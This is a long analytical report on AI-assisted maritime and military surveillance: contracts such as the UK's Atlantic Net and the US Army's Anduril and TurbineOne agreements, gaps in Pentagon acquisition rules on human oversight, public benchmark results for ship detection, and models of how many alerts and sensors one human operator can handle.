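The October notice does not establish whether the ministry had taken its own analysts out of the chain and left the checking to the company. The notice is brief, leaves most of the detail to the bidders' documents and refers readers back to the May notice. Information that goes "direct" to a senior commander may well reach analysts on the commander's headquarters staff first, or "direct" may simply mean that it doesn't pass through a warship on the way. But "information" could equally cover a finished assessment by company employees, and the ministry did not repeat that navy staff would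 do the analysis.

Later statements don't make clear how the Royal Navy and the company will divide the work. In its November announcement, the ministry called Atlantic Net "a single surveillance service" that would give warships and Astute-class submarines earlier warning, and a capability "directed by the Royal Navy". The Navy could direct the service by choosing where the sensors go and what they look for, while the company checks the alerts. Schuler (2026), in *UK Launches 'Atlantic Net' to Track Russian Submarines and Protect Undersea Cables*, writes that Ocean Infinity will help "develop and operate" the network, which doesn't specify who does what either.

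Ocean Infinity's existing business offers a hint about the first of the operator's jobs, running the sensors. *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People* (Haagensen, 2026) describes the company's coastal surveillance work in the Middle East, where several uncrewed vessels can work at once under a control centre ashore. Operators at the centre "monitor activity and intervene when required". Haagensen, who runs the company's data services, doesn't say how many vessels each operator handles or who judges whether something the vessels detect is a threat. A contract for hunting submarines could also divide that work differently.

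Steve Prest, a retired Royal Navy commodore, told Forces News that few navies contract out anti-submarine work and that Ocean Infinity could be the first company to do it. He compared Atlantic Net to buying images from commercial satellite firms, which armed forces already do. The comparison fits the May notice fairly well, because a government analyst can disagree with the seller about what a purchased image shows, and a navy analyst who received the sound could do the same. If the company supplied only its conclusions, the navy would have much less to check them against.

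Auditing a service poses a similar problem, since the company holds the sensors and, unless the contract provides otherwise, the recordings. The navy knows where its own submarines are, so it could send one through the area unannounced and see whether an alert arrived. A handful of such tests would reveal a system that misses most submarines, but they couldn't give a precise detection rate, and the results might not hold for Russian submarines, which sound different from British ones. According to the tender notice, each partner will have a contract with its own "milestones, deliverables and commercial terms". If those terms tie payment to the detection rate, a lot of money would depend on the test results. If the navy pays only for hours of coverage, the company could meet its targets with sensors that detect very little.

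Atlantic Net also contributes to a larger programme, Atlantic Bastion, in which the uncrewed network will work with frigates, submarines and patrol aircraft. Naval News' *UK Takes First Acquisition Steps for Atlantic Net ASW ISR Capability* (2025) reports that the government's 2025 defence review linked the programme's AI-assisted listening to a "digital targeting web" meant to speed up decisions about targets. Scott adds that the Type 93 could carry weapons. The navy would then have an obvious reason to run those vessels with its own sailors, because their legal position differs from that of company staff.

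The contractor phase may continue past 2030, when the original plan suggests it will end. The Royal Navy's slide allowed for Atlantic Net to continue in a "steady state" instead of moving to navy-owned vessels. On 1 December 2026, the government published a defence finance strategy that committed £1.5 billion to mixing crewed and uncrewed vessels. According to Shephard's *Royal Navy explores new commercial models to accelerate autonomous capability*, the strategy signalled that industry could own, operate and finance more of the future fleet.

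### The US Army's agreements with Anduril and TurbineOne

The US Army has signed a much larger agreement with Anduril, worth up to $20 billion and running to March 2036. The Jerusalem Post reports that it covers the Lattice software along with hardware, data, computing infrastructure and technical support, and replaces more than 120 procurement actions. The Army will set the funding and place of work for each order.

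Officials said the agreement was mainly about speed and compatibility. An Army-led counter-drone task force said that Lattice would give American forces a shared picture of the airspace, and that a single agreement would let them buy and field the technology faster. The Jerusalem Post's account does not mention how many people will watch that picture, what detection rate Lattice must reach or who will audit it. The individual orders may well set such conditions, and may also determine how involved Anduril's support staff are in the operator's work, since the company is selling services as well as software.

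Under the Army's $98.9 million contract with TurbineOne, the soldiers are the operators. According to OODA Loop, the software helps them identify a threat and decide how to respond "without relying on analysts sitting miles away". In a small unit, the person who receives the alert may also have the authority to act on it. That saves time and may be the only workable arrangement when jamming has cut the unit off, but it also removes a second person who might have recognised a false alarm.

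OODA Loop's short summary of the contract contains nothing about testing or auditing. Both would be harder than usual with this product, because soldiers can retune the detection models themselves. Two units could soon be running different versions, and a test of the version the Army bought would not show how well either unit's version worked.

### How far the Pentagon's rules require oversight

Contracts of this kind are subject to general purchasing rules, and Lugo and Davis examined whether the American rules cover what an office should do when the software contains AI. Following real programmes would have taken years and required internal documents, so they invented a programme. Their "Targeting AI" combines images, radar and intercepted signals and recommends targets to a person who makes the final decision. It has to run near the front line, where connections are poor.

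Lugo and Davis took this programme through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software. They did the same with an invented flight-planning programme, which calculates fuel-efficient routes and contains no trained model. The comparison was meant to separate problems with AI from problems that the rules cause for any software. For each programme, they examined data, testing, cybersecurity, upkeep after delivery, and human oversight. They then rated the rules' support for the AI programme as explicit, partial or absent. An explicit rating required something definite, such as a direct order, a named responsible role or a trigger for a decision.

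Testing was rated explicit and the other four were rated partial. The Pentagon has published a good deal about human oversight, including ethical principles and a 2022 strategy for responsible AI, but oversight fell short because the pathway doesn't turn this guidance into requirements. No office has to write an oversight plan or pass an oversight review, so a programme can move from planning to development before anyone has verified that the operator will be able to override the system or switch it off. Ordinary checks were enough for the flight planner because a person can work through the fuel, weight and weather to see whether the route is right, but nobody can check a trained model's recommendation that way.

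The partial rating for upkeep is relevant to who can change the software. Lugo and Davis found reasonable support for monitoring a system after delivery, but no standard for how far performance must fall before someone retrains the model, or for when a changed model needs new approval. They warn that an office could skip necessary checks by treating a new model as a routine software update.

The author with experience of defence purchasing assigned all these ratings, so Lugo and Davis acknowledge that they can't report how often a second rater would have agreed. The line between explicit and partial is also debatable. Testing and human oversight both had supplementary guidance, and testing earned the higher rating only with its help. Testing rated higher because every programme must write a test strategy, to which the extra guidance can attach, while no such document is required for oversight.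 That distinction is sensible, but another expert might have rated the two more alike.

The study also covers only written planning requirements, so it doesn't show whether offices plan for oversight without being required to, or whether they follow the plans they write. Lugo and Davis looked at no real contracts, and they say their findings may apply less well to other kinds of AI purchase. They distinguish AI built into a particular military system, for which a programme office handles testing and upgrades, from large licence and platform deals such as those with Palantir. The Army's agreement with Anduril looks more like a licence or platform deal, so the pathway's gaps may not be the ones that matter most there.

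They recommend a separate track for AI within the pathway, with mandatory content on human oversight and defined triggers for retraining and renewed approval. They argue that the present rules require an office to know already what to ask for, and that an office that doesn't is more likely to accept the contractor's approach.

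## Tests of how well the software detects and identifies

Public tests help buyers judge what detection rate is realistic to write into a contract, because researchers usually publish the data and the task along with the score. Recent results range from a 98% detection rate for ships crossing a cable to no better than chance at recognising an unfamiliar ship by its sound. Much of that range comes from differences in how closely each test resembled the software's training data.

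### Ships in satellite radar images

Radar satellites work at night and through cloud. In the free images from Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites, a ship appears as a few bright pixels. *DarkVesselNet* (2026) lists wakes, buoys, platforms and shore structures among the things that detectors confuse with ships.

The best-known public contest, held in 2021, drew more than 2,000 competitors, who worked with 991 large Sentinel-1 images (Paolo, Lin and colleagues, 2022, *xView3-SAR*). The winner had an F1 score of 0.77 for finding ships and fixed structures. F1 combines precision and detection rate into one number between 0 and 1, and a low value for either pulls it down. Within two kilometres of the shore, where rocks, piers and stray echoes resemble ships, the winner scored 0.53. The team behind Skylight came fourth, with 0.73 overall and 0.47 near the shore. These scores exclude the hardest cases,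 because the organisers did not count objects that labellers were "mostly guessing" were vessels.

Scores have risen since then, but on different images. Paltrinieri, Diecidue and colleagues (2026), in *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets*, trained a detector on much sharper radar images and reached an F1 of 0.857 on test images from the same collection. Another team's specialised detector reached 0.89. Paltrinieri and colleagues' detector scored 0.796 on a small private set with ten-metre pixels, like those in the 2021 contest. This is barely above the 2021 winner's score, so it is hard to tell how much detection in ordinary Sentinel-1 images has improved.

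Vinge, Belenguer-Plomer and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness using Latent Space Representations*, report a precision of 94%, a detection rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 5.8%. Their detector works from heavily compressed images, which would suit a slow data link. They tested it on 18,970 patches of water around American ports, exactly half of which contained a vessel. The 94% depends heavily on that even split, and the sea is much emptier. Each patch is about 2.6 kilometres across, so an average image from the 2021 contest would divide into roughly 10,000 of them. If 100 of those contained a ship, the software would, at the same rates, find 84 and raise about 570 false alarms, for a precision of 13%. There would be fewer false alarms if open ocean is easier than water near a port, which it may well be.

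Identifying a ship is harder than finding it. Vinge and colleagues' software sorted vessels into three broad types with 62% accuracy. They found that it was mostly separating ships longer than 100 metres from shorter ones.

A model that can tell ship types apart in one satellite's images can lose that ability on another's. Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, tested six models on cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share correct for each type so that a common type can't dominate. The best model scored 53% when trained and tested on Sentinel-1 images. When the models were trained on Sentinel-1 and tested on sharper images from a Chinese satellite, the best score was 33%, the same as guessing. That model's ordinary accuracy was still 64.5%,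 because it labelled almost everything as cargo. It correctly identified 99.76% of the cargo ships but none of the tankers or fishing vessels.

### Underwater sounds

The strongest recent detection result comes from a fibre-optic cable between Wales and Dublin. Tian, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Sea-Scan*, recorded signals from the cable for 35 days. Their software detected 444 of 454 ship crossings in the test data (97.8%) and gave false alarms in nine of 454 quiet periods (1.98%). Six of the ten missed ships were more than 85 kilometres out, where the signal is noisier, so the detection rate is probably lower at the far end of the cable. Ramirez-Torres and colleagues had a detection rate of 80% off Zeebrugge, but they scored short slices of time rather than whole crossings, which gave their software fewer chances to detect each ship.

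Each quiet period covered five kilometres of cable for half an hour. The 108 kilometres of cable offshore amount to about 1,040 blocks of that size a day. If all were quiet, a rate of 1.98% would produce around 20 false alarms a day.

Some of the nine "false" alarms were probably ships. They came from the 4,343 periods in which AIS showed no ship nearby. Tian and colleagues also ran the software on all of these periods, and it flagged 42. They examined the 42 by hand, found tones typical of ships, and reported them as possible vessels with their transponders off. AIS can't show whether any of these were ships, and the team had no other record of what was there.

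Tests of sound classifiers have a different problem, called data leakage. Researchers usually cut long recordings into clips of a few seconds, then divide the clips at random between training and testing. Two clips of the same ship taken moments apart sound almost identical, so a model can score well by matching the particular ship or that day's background noise, without learning what ships of one type, such as tankers or tugs, have in common.

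In *UniqueShip*, Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of having the same ships in both training and testing. They divided the same recordings in two ways, once at random and once with each ship confined to either training or testing. Separating the ships lowered accuracy from 88.8% to 41.6% on one popular collection and from 71.0% to 58.8% on another, DeepShip. They also built a larger collection, and on a part of it with 3,175 ships and five labels, the best model's accuracy fell from 82.6% to 66.5%.

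The researchers who built the small classifier for gliders re-examined their near-perfect score in *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification* (Soti, Sone and colleagues, 2026). A different model reached 99.1% accuracy on the same clips. On DeepShip, where they did not divide any recording between training and test data, their best F1 was 0.72. They also rebuilt another team's model, which had a published accuracy of 95%, and measured 62%. The original publication left out several details of the method, which may explain part of the gap.

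The 0.72 figure is probably still too high. DeepShip has 609 recordings of only 265 ships, so a model can be trained on one recording of a ship and tested on another. Hashemi and colleagues' random split of DeepShip allowed this too, and their F1 fell from 0.70 to 0.56 when they kept any ship from appearing in both the training and test sets.

Even the strict version of their test uses only recordings from two microphones in the Strait of Georgia, off western Canada, each made with a single ship within two kilometres. Elsewhere, differences in depth, seabed and background noise change the sound that reaches the microphone. *From Human Speech to Ocean Signals* (2026) describes a conventional classifier whose performance collapsed when researchers trained it on the Canadian recordings and tested it on recordings of passenger ships from a different collection. A model adapted from speech recognition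 performed better, so some of the loss may be avoidable.

A patrol may also meet a kind of vessel that no one has recorded. *Multi-Spectrogram Test-Time Adaptation for Open-Set Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition on Recording-Ordered Streams* (2026) describes a test that is closer to this situation. The test includes ship types absent from the training data, changes the conditions without warning, and lets the software answer "reject" instead of choosing a label.

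Helsing says its software can tell apart individual ships of the same class. *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise* (2026) describes a similar public test, in which a model had to match recordings of the same ship from separate passages. Extra training on ships recorded by a new network of microphones improved the model's results for those ships. On seven ships held back from that training, it did no better than chance, and neither did an automated method based on the tones in a ship's noise. Seven ships is a small sample, and Helsing has naval recordings that university researchers lack. Still, Helsing's claim could hold for ships that a navy has recorded several times but not for a submarine on its first patrol.

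### Vehicles and vessels in camera images

A project paid for by the European Defence Fund tested whether free software is good enough for military images. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) ran eight families of public detectors on 3,316 video frames of people and vehicles, including tanks, filmed in France and Norway. The project kept the footage private, so none of the models could have been trained on it.

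The best model had an average precision of 29%. This measure summarises precision across all detection rates, and it counts a detection only if the software draws a box that fits the object reasonably well. This rule can be harsh, and a model sometimes lost credit for finding a tank because its box left out the gun barrel. On small objects seen from the air, no model scored above 10% on a stricter version of the measure.

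Products such as Maven presumably have military training data, so these figures are a poor guide to how they perform. But the figures show that a force can't just download a detector and use it. Liezenga and colleagues also retrained the models on civilian drone footage of Chinese cities, which raised one model's score on aerial images from 17.5% to 27.1% but cut its score on ground-level images from 26.9% to 18.9%. Soldiers who retrain a detector for one job could make it worse at another without noticing.

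Results can also vary widely within a single war. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, used a general-purpose model to sort 289 pictures of military vehicles from three Ukrainian videos into types such as trucks and self-propelled artillery. It was right 81% of the time on the first video, 45% on the second and 88% on the third. They attributed the difference to video quality. The researchers had already cut the vehicles out of the frames, so the model didn't have to find them.

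Rain, smoke, camouflage and trees hide the shapes that a detector relies on. The French and Norwegian footage can't show how much snow affects detection, because all the ground-level film came from Norway and all the aerial film from France. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) lists road layout, lighting and camera angle among the differences between places that lower a detector's score in a new area. Its method uses loosely labelled images from the new area, and improved average precision by 4% to 23% compared with training only on images from the old area. An armed force would need to collect those images before relying on the detector there.

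At sea, the main difficulty is often that ships look small in the image. According to *WUTDet* (2026), most ships seen on camera in real navigation are far away and fill only a small part of the picture, but existing collections of ship photographs contain too many large ships. A detector can do very well on such a collection and still miss many of the distant ships a lookout would want to know about.

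### Missing and false broadcasts

A ship that a sensor detects without a matching AIS broadcast may be operating legally. Many vessels under 15 to 20 metres don't have to carry AIS, according to *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness on Inland Waterways* (2025). For larger ships, the international rules depend on gross tonnage, a measure of internal volume. Paltrinieri and colleagues give the thresholds as 300 for ships on international voyages and 500 for others, with AIS required on passenger ships of any size.

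A radar image doesn't show a ship's internal volume, so Paltrinieri and colleagues estimated tonnage from length and width. The average error was 14% when they used the true dimensions and 58% when they used the software's estimates from the image. With an error that large, a 300-ton ship could be estimated at about 130 or 470 tons, so the software would often fail to determine whether a silent ship near the threshold was breaking the rules.

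Broadcasts can also be wrong without the crew's knowledge. AIS normally transmits the position that the ship's satellite navigation receiver calculates. Jamming stops the receiver from calculating a position, and spoofing feeds it counterfeit signals so that it calculates a false position while appearing to work normally. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (2026) treats the two separately, because jamming shows up mainly as interrupted transmissions and spoofing as distorted tracks.

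In a system that matches AIS with radar, spoofing makes the real ship seem silent and shows a second ship at the false position. Interference usually covers a wide area, so many innocent ships could lose their match at once, and the operator would have to distinguish them from any ship that had deliberately switched off its AIS.

To find AIS spoofing, Winkel, Willems and colleagues (2026), in *SeaSpoofFinder*, searched worldwide data for groups of ships whose positions made the same impossible jump. They found recurring cases in waters that navies care about, including the Baltic, the Black Sea and the Haifa area. Their filters also let through some false positives, such as gaps in the data or positions that jumped back to port, and they caution that AIS alone can't establish who was responsible. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026) also relies on agreement between neighbouring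 ships, together with a model of how ships can physically move, to find places where interference persists. A surveillance system could use such checks to give AIS less weight in an affected area, though it would then identify fewer ships automatically.

Software that matches ships between images can confuse similar ships in crowded water. Castro Traba and colleagues report that their satellite software had a precision and detection rate above 0.80 on all but one pair of images. For those figures, they counted a match as correct if the two ships were of the same type and size and in the same place. The scores were lower when they counted only matches confirmed to be the same ship, particularly in busy anchorages where similar ships use the same spots. Since the satellite reports only ships it can't pair, it could miss a departure if a similar ship had taken the berth.

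Missing broadcasts also distort the tests. Vinge and colleagues acknowledge that their "empty" patches include some ships that were not transmitting. The tests therefore count finding one of those ships as a false alarm and missing it as a correct answer.

### Company claims beside the public results

None of the public tests covers a company's product, and the companies may have much better data. Comparing a company's claim with these tests still helps identify which questions the claim leaves open.

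| Company claim | Nearest public result | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Helsing: 90% accuracy in classifying sounds | 66.5% with five labels, on ships absent from training (Hashemi and colleagues) | The list of labels, and whether the test ships were also in the training data |
| L3Harris: an operator saw it find vessels from 7 metres long | Under 10% average precision on small objects on land, seen from the air (Liezenga and colleagues) | Detection rate for each length of vessel at each range |
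| TurbineOne: soldiers "validated" the system | 45% to 88% on three videos from Ukraine (Alblas and colleagues) | Scores for the version that each unit uses |

Helsing's figure could be right. Hashemi and colleagues found that doubling the number of ships in the training data added about 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. At that pace, going from 66.5% to 90% would take several hundred times as many ships, so extra ships alone probably don't explain the figure. Better models, cleaner recordings or longer listening could contribute. In one of Soti and colleagues' experiments, F1 rose from 0.62 to 0.70 when they combined the clips from each recording into a single answer. Helsing may also have used easier categories or tested on ships that were already in its training data.

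*AI in Maritime Surveillance* says that SEA.AI has validated its cameras from Arctic waters to equatorial coasts, but it gives no scores for any of these conditions. Rahmat reports in *DSTA, Singapore navy develop AI-powered vessel-classifying tool* that Singapore's government-developed system classifies a vessel in under a second, while a person can take up to 20 seconds. This report also gives no accuracy figure for either the system or the person.

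A daily count of false alarms in the buyer's own waters would be more useful than a false alarm rate, because a rate of 2% could mean about 20 false alarms a day on the Irish Sea cable. None of the companies publishes a daily count.

A buyer also needs the misses broken down by type of target, because a navy could not tell from an overall score that the software was weak on the one type it had bought the system to find. Paolo and colleagues found that the winning model in the 2021 contest generally did better on larger vessels, and that small ones were harder to find in the Adriatic than elsewhere, possibly because more of the small vessels there have non-metal hulls. For underwater sound, Hashemi and colleagues found that the characteristics of the individual ship predicted errors far better than its distance from the microphone did. A company that wants to keep the breakdown secret could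 still give it to the customer in confidence.

Compiling the breakdown takes time because someone has to look through the errors for a pattern. Alblas and colleagues tried to speed this up with software that groups images by their surroundings and describes each group in words. It worked fairly well on photographs of dogs, but on military images the descriptions of different groups overlapped. The team concluded that the method can't yet replace manual checking.

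The last thing to ask for is evidence that the software's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If it marks 100 alerts as 90% certain, about 90 should be real. Awais and colleagues tested a less demanding requirement, that a model should assign lower confidence to a type of ship absent from its training. Using two collections of images, they left out one type at a time and scored how well confidence separated the unfamiliar ships from the familiar ones. A score of 50% is no better than chance. In three of the six cases, even the best model scored below 50%, so it tended to assign higher confidence to the unfamiliar ships. Another method, based on how far an image lies from the training examples, reached 88% in one case but only 48% in another. An operator who checks the least certain alerts first could therefore check the most unusual ships last.

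## What models predict about one person supervising many sensors

Helsing has not published how many alerts its gliders send, but a buyer can make a first estimate of the operator's workload from the number of contacts the sensors pick up, the share that are real targets, and the software's error rates.

### Three targets in 30,000 contacts

In an invented example, a navy has 300 gliders at sea. Together they classify 30,000 contacts a day, three of which are real targets. The software detects 95% of real targets and has a false alarm rate of 1%, about half the rate that Tian and colleagues measured on the Irish Sea cable.

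On an average day, the software flags 2.85 of the three targets and about 300 of the 29,997 harmless contacts. Fewer than 1% of these roughly 303 alerts are real targets. One person on continuous watch would have under five minutes to check each alert. If each check takes ten minutes, the day's alerts take about 50 hours. The navy then needs just over two people on watch at all times, which means employing nine or ten operators.

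If the false alarm rate is instead 0.1% and everything else stays the same, the operator gets about 33 alerts a day, of which about 9% are real. Checking them takes five and a half hours, which one person on watch can manage.

A buyer should therefore ask first for the daily count of false alarms. The detection rate matters for other reasons, but it barely affects the workload, since raising it from 95% to 100% would add about one alert a week. An accuracy figure is even less useful, because a program that never raised an alert would be 99.99% accurate, compared with 99% for the software with the 1% false alarm rate.

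The buyer also needs to know how many harmless contacts the supplier tested. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a test with 1,000 harmless contacts would produce one false alarm on average, and often none. Measuring a rate that low with any confidence would take tens of thousands of harmless contacts.

Precision depends on how rare the targets are and on the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, gives the smallest ratio that will achieve a chosen precision:

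likelihood ratio = a/(1 − a) × (1 − p)/p

Here, a is the precision the buyer wants and p is the share of contacts that are real targets. Pollanen was studying American tools that predict which defendants will commit a violent offence before trial, but the formula holds for any yes-or-no flag, including one that a person raises. In the invented example, p is one in 10,000, so half the alerts will be real only if the ratio is at least 9,999. The software's ratio is 95 at the higher false alarm rate and 950 at the lower one. To reach 9,999 with a 95% detection rate, the software would have to cut false alarms to about three a day.

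If a check takes ten minutes and missing a submarine is serious, a navy may find it acceptable for 9% of its alerts to be real, rather than half. But a supplier can't raise that percentage just by correcting the software's confidence scores. Pollanen proves that rescaling the scores doesn't change the likelihood ratio at each threshold, as long as the contacts stay in the same order.

Another idea is to require several suspicious signs before raising an alert. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, an earlier paper by Pollanen (2025), shows how misleading the odds can be. It models a system that checks 1,000 indicators, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has practically no chance of matching 15 particular indicators, but about a 0.02% chance of matching any 15 or more, which is enough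 to flag 226 people in a city of a million.

At that rate, 30,000 harmless contacts would produce about seven false alarms a day, which is manageable. But if the supplier doubled the number of indicators to 2,000 and left the threshold at 15, there would be about 2,500 a day. A risk score for ships that adds up many weak indicators could become less reliable in the same way as the supplier connects new sources of data, although real indicators overlap more than those in this simple model.

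### Choosing the alert threshold

Detection software commonly gives each contact a score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Signal detection theory describes the effect of moving that threshold. In its simplest version, the scores of real targets and harmless contacts form two overlapping bell curves. The distance between their peaks, measured in standard deviations, is the detector's sensitivity. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more targets. Only a more sensitive detector, whose curves lie further apart, can reduce both false alarms and missed targets.

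The software in the invented example has a sensitivity of about 4. The supplier would have to build a better detector, with a sensitivity of about 4.7, to cut the false alarm rate to 0.1% and still flag 95% of targets. If the supplier reached 0.1% just by raising the threshold, the detection rate would fall to 81%.

| False alarm rate | Detection rate | Alerts a day | Share that are real | Checking time a day | Targets missed in 30 days, out of 90 |
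|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 303 | 0.9% | 50 hours | 4 or 5 |
| 0.1% | 81% | 32 | 7.5% | 5.4 hours | 17 |
| 0.01% | 60% | 5 | 37% | 48 minutes | 36 |

Changing the setting from 0.1% to 1% adds about 650 false alarms, or 108 hours of checking, for each extra target the software flags. A navy looking for missile submarines might consider the extra detections worth the work, but it would need enough staff to do it. If a lone operator had time to check only 144 of the 303 alerts at the 1% setting, and chose them at random, they would check alerts for 45% of the targets. At the 0.1% setting, the same operator could check every alert, which would cover 81% of the targets.

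These figures depend on the scores following bell curves. In practice, strange but harmless contacts may get high scores more often than the curves predict, in which case raising the threshold would remove fewer false alarms than the table shows.

The theory also gives a rule for the best threshold. The software should raise an alert when the contact's score is β times as likely to come from a target as from a harmless contact, where

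β = (harmless contacts ÷ targets) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The threshold should be stricter when targets are rarer and looser when a miss would be worse. Engineers can estimate how rare targets are. How much weight to give a miss is a judgement about what the navy can tolerate missing, but an engineer at the supplier may well end up making it.

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, point out that designers and users may weigh missed detections and false alarms differently. In an experiment reported in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), they set one detector to two different thresholds. At the first, it flagged 87% of defective factory items and 13% of good ones. At the second, it flagged 99.6% of defective items but also 65% of good ones. Since 40% of the items were defective, a flagged item was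 defective 82% of the time at the first threshold and 51% at the second. An unflagged item was good 91% of the time at the first threshold and 99% at the second.

The operator has to know the detection threshold to interpret an alert or the absence of one. Little is public about who chooses the threshold in the systems navies use. The Ministry of Defence's notices for Atlantic Net did not specify who would, and TurbineOne lets soldiers retune the models themselves. A supplier whose payment depends on the detection rate has a reason to set the threshold low and leave the navy to deal with the false alarms. If the supplier also employs the operators, it has a reason to set the threshold high. A contract could at least name who may change the threshold and require the operator's screen to show it.

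### Fan-out and waiting time

Robotics researchers usually start from the number of vehicles instead of the number of alerts. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), consider a robot that its user leaves alone. Its performance gradually declines. The neglect time is how long this takes to reach the lowest acceptable level, and the interaction time is how long the user needs to put the robot right. The number of robots one person can handle is then

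fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a robot can manage alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person can run ten of them.

Olsen and Goodrich meant the formula for people directing robots, but it can also cover alerts. In the invented example with the 1% false alarm rate, each glider sends about one alert a day and each check takes ten minutes, so fan-out is about 143. With the 0.1% rate and the original 95% detection rate, each glider sends an alert about every nine days, and fan-out rises to about 1,300. The claim "hundreds of gliders per operator" could therefore be false for one version of the software and true for another, even with the same gliders and operator.

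Steering and assigning tasks are easier to scale up than handling alerts. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), on military swarms, explains that when an operator sends one command to many robots, the interaction time is divided among them. Havoc's interface works this way. The time spent on alerts can't be divided like this unless several sensors detect the same ship and the software merges their alerts into one.

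A longer neglect time isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich note that a robot can go longer without attention if it drives more slowly, but it then takes longer to reach its goal. They also expect each interaction to take more effort as the number of robots grows, because the user has more to remember. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that performance levelled off at about eight robots per person in early tests with simulated robots, but it also found tasks with no such plateau.

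Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) point out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that the formula ignores false alarms and assumes the operator switches from one robot to the next in an ideal sequence, which also makes it optimistic. In surveillance, false alarms may make up most of the operator's work. The figure of 143 gliders allows for them only because it counts every alert, real or false, as an interaction.

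Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time that a vehicle spends waiting for help:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs attention. To measure both kinds of wait, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated armed drones. The average wait was 35 seconds when the operator was busy and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed the problem. Including these waits cut the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The 36% cut was for the most automated version, which armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Even in this version, with a human on the loop who had little routine work, unnoticed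 problems accounted for a substantial loss.

Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. Cummings and Mitchell present the formula as an upper limit, not an exact prediction. The formula also counts waiting time as time the operator spends, which is debatable because an alert in a queue takes no effort until somebody opens it. In the invented example, an average wait of ten minutes would halve the fan-out from 143 to about 72, even though the operator would have no more alerts to check. The lower figure is better read as a limit on how many gliders one person can supervise promptly.

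### When alerts arrive together

An operator who needs ten minutes to check each alert can't keep up with an average of one every ten minutes, because alerts don't arrive at even intervals. When two arrive together, one has to wait, and an operator who is already busy all day has no spare time to catch up.

By the standard queueing formula, waiting times grow faster than the number of alerts. Suppose alerts arrive at random and each check takes exactly ten minutes. With 33 alerts a day, an alert waits about a minute and a half on average before the operator opens it. With 100 a day, the average wait is 11 minutes. With 130 a day, it is 46 minutes and the operator is busy 90% of the time, although one person could theoretically check 144 alerts a day.

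Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the invented example, 70% would be about 100 alerts a day for each person on watch, so 303 alerts would require three people instead of just over two.

Random arrival is a somewhat optimistic assumption, because many alerts have a common cause. A storm or a fishing fleet leaving harbour might trigger dozens of gliders within an hour. Jamming can make ships across a whole area lose their AIS match. Gliders that surface on the same schedule will report at the same time. If all 33 of a day's alerts arrived at once, the operator would still be busy for only 23% of the day, but the last alert would wait more than five hours. In that time, a ship at ten knots would travel 53 nautical miles. An enemy could exploit this by setting off false alarms just before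 sending a submarine through.

Pollanen argues in a 2025 paper that shared events, such as storms, push the number of false alerts above any estimate that treats each case as independent. That is right if the event makes every harmless contact more likely to trigger the software. If the event only bunches together alarms that would have happened anyway, the daily total stays the same, and a buyer who looked only at daily totals would miss the bunching.

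*Reverse to Advance* (2026) studies robots that learn to handle objects. From tests of one robot at a time, it estimates that a person helping ten robots would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. It gives the same warning that these averages don't limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long they can wait. It suggests staggering the robots' schedules and pausing any robot that is waiting for help. A navy could stagger the times at which its gliders surface, but a submarine would keep moving while an alert waited for the operator.

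### How much of the decision is the operator's

Even an operator with plenty of time may add little to what the software has already decided. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure this. They call the result causal responsibility, meaning the person's own share in determining what happens, which is separate from blame or legal liability. The measure uses entropy, a number for how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has none. The person's share is

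share = entropy of the decision once the machine's output is known ÷ entropy of the decision

Suppose the software labels half of all contacts as targets and the operator makes the final decision on each. The operator's share is zero if they always agree with the software, because anyone who knows its output then also knows the decision, and 100% if they ignore it completely. An operator who overrules the software one time in ten, equally often whether or not it labels the contact a target, has a share of 47%. At one time in a hundred, the share is 8%. The share is not the same as the percentage of decisions the operator changes.

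The operator's share also depends on which decisions are counted. In the invented example with 33 alerts a day, if the operator forwards five and dismisses 28, the share is 100% when only alerts are counted, because the software flagged all 33 alike and its output can't explain why five went forward. The share is about 29% when all 30,000 contacts are counted, because the software alone settled the other 29,967. Both calculations are correct, so a supplier could quote the first figure and a critic the second.

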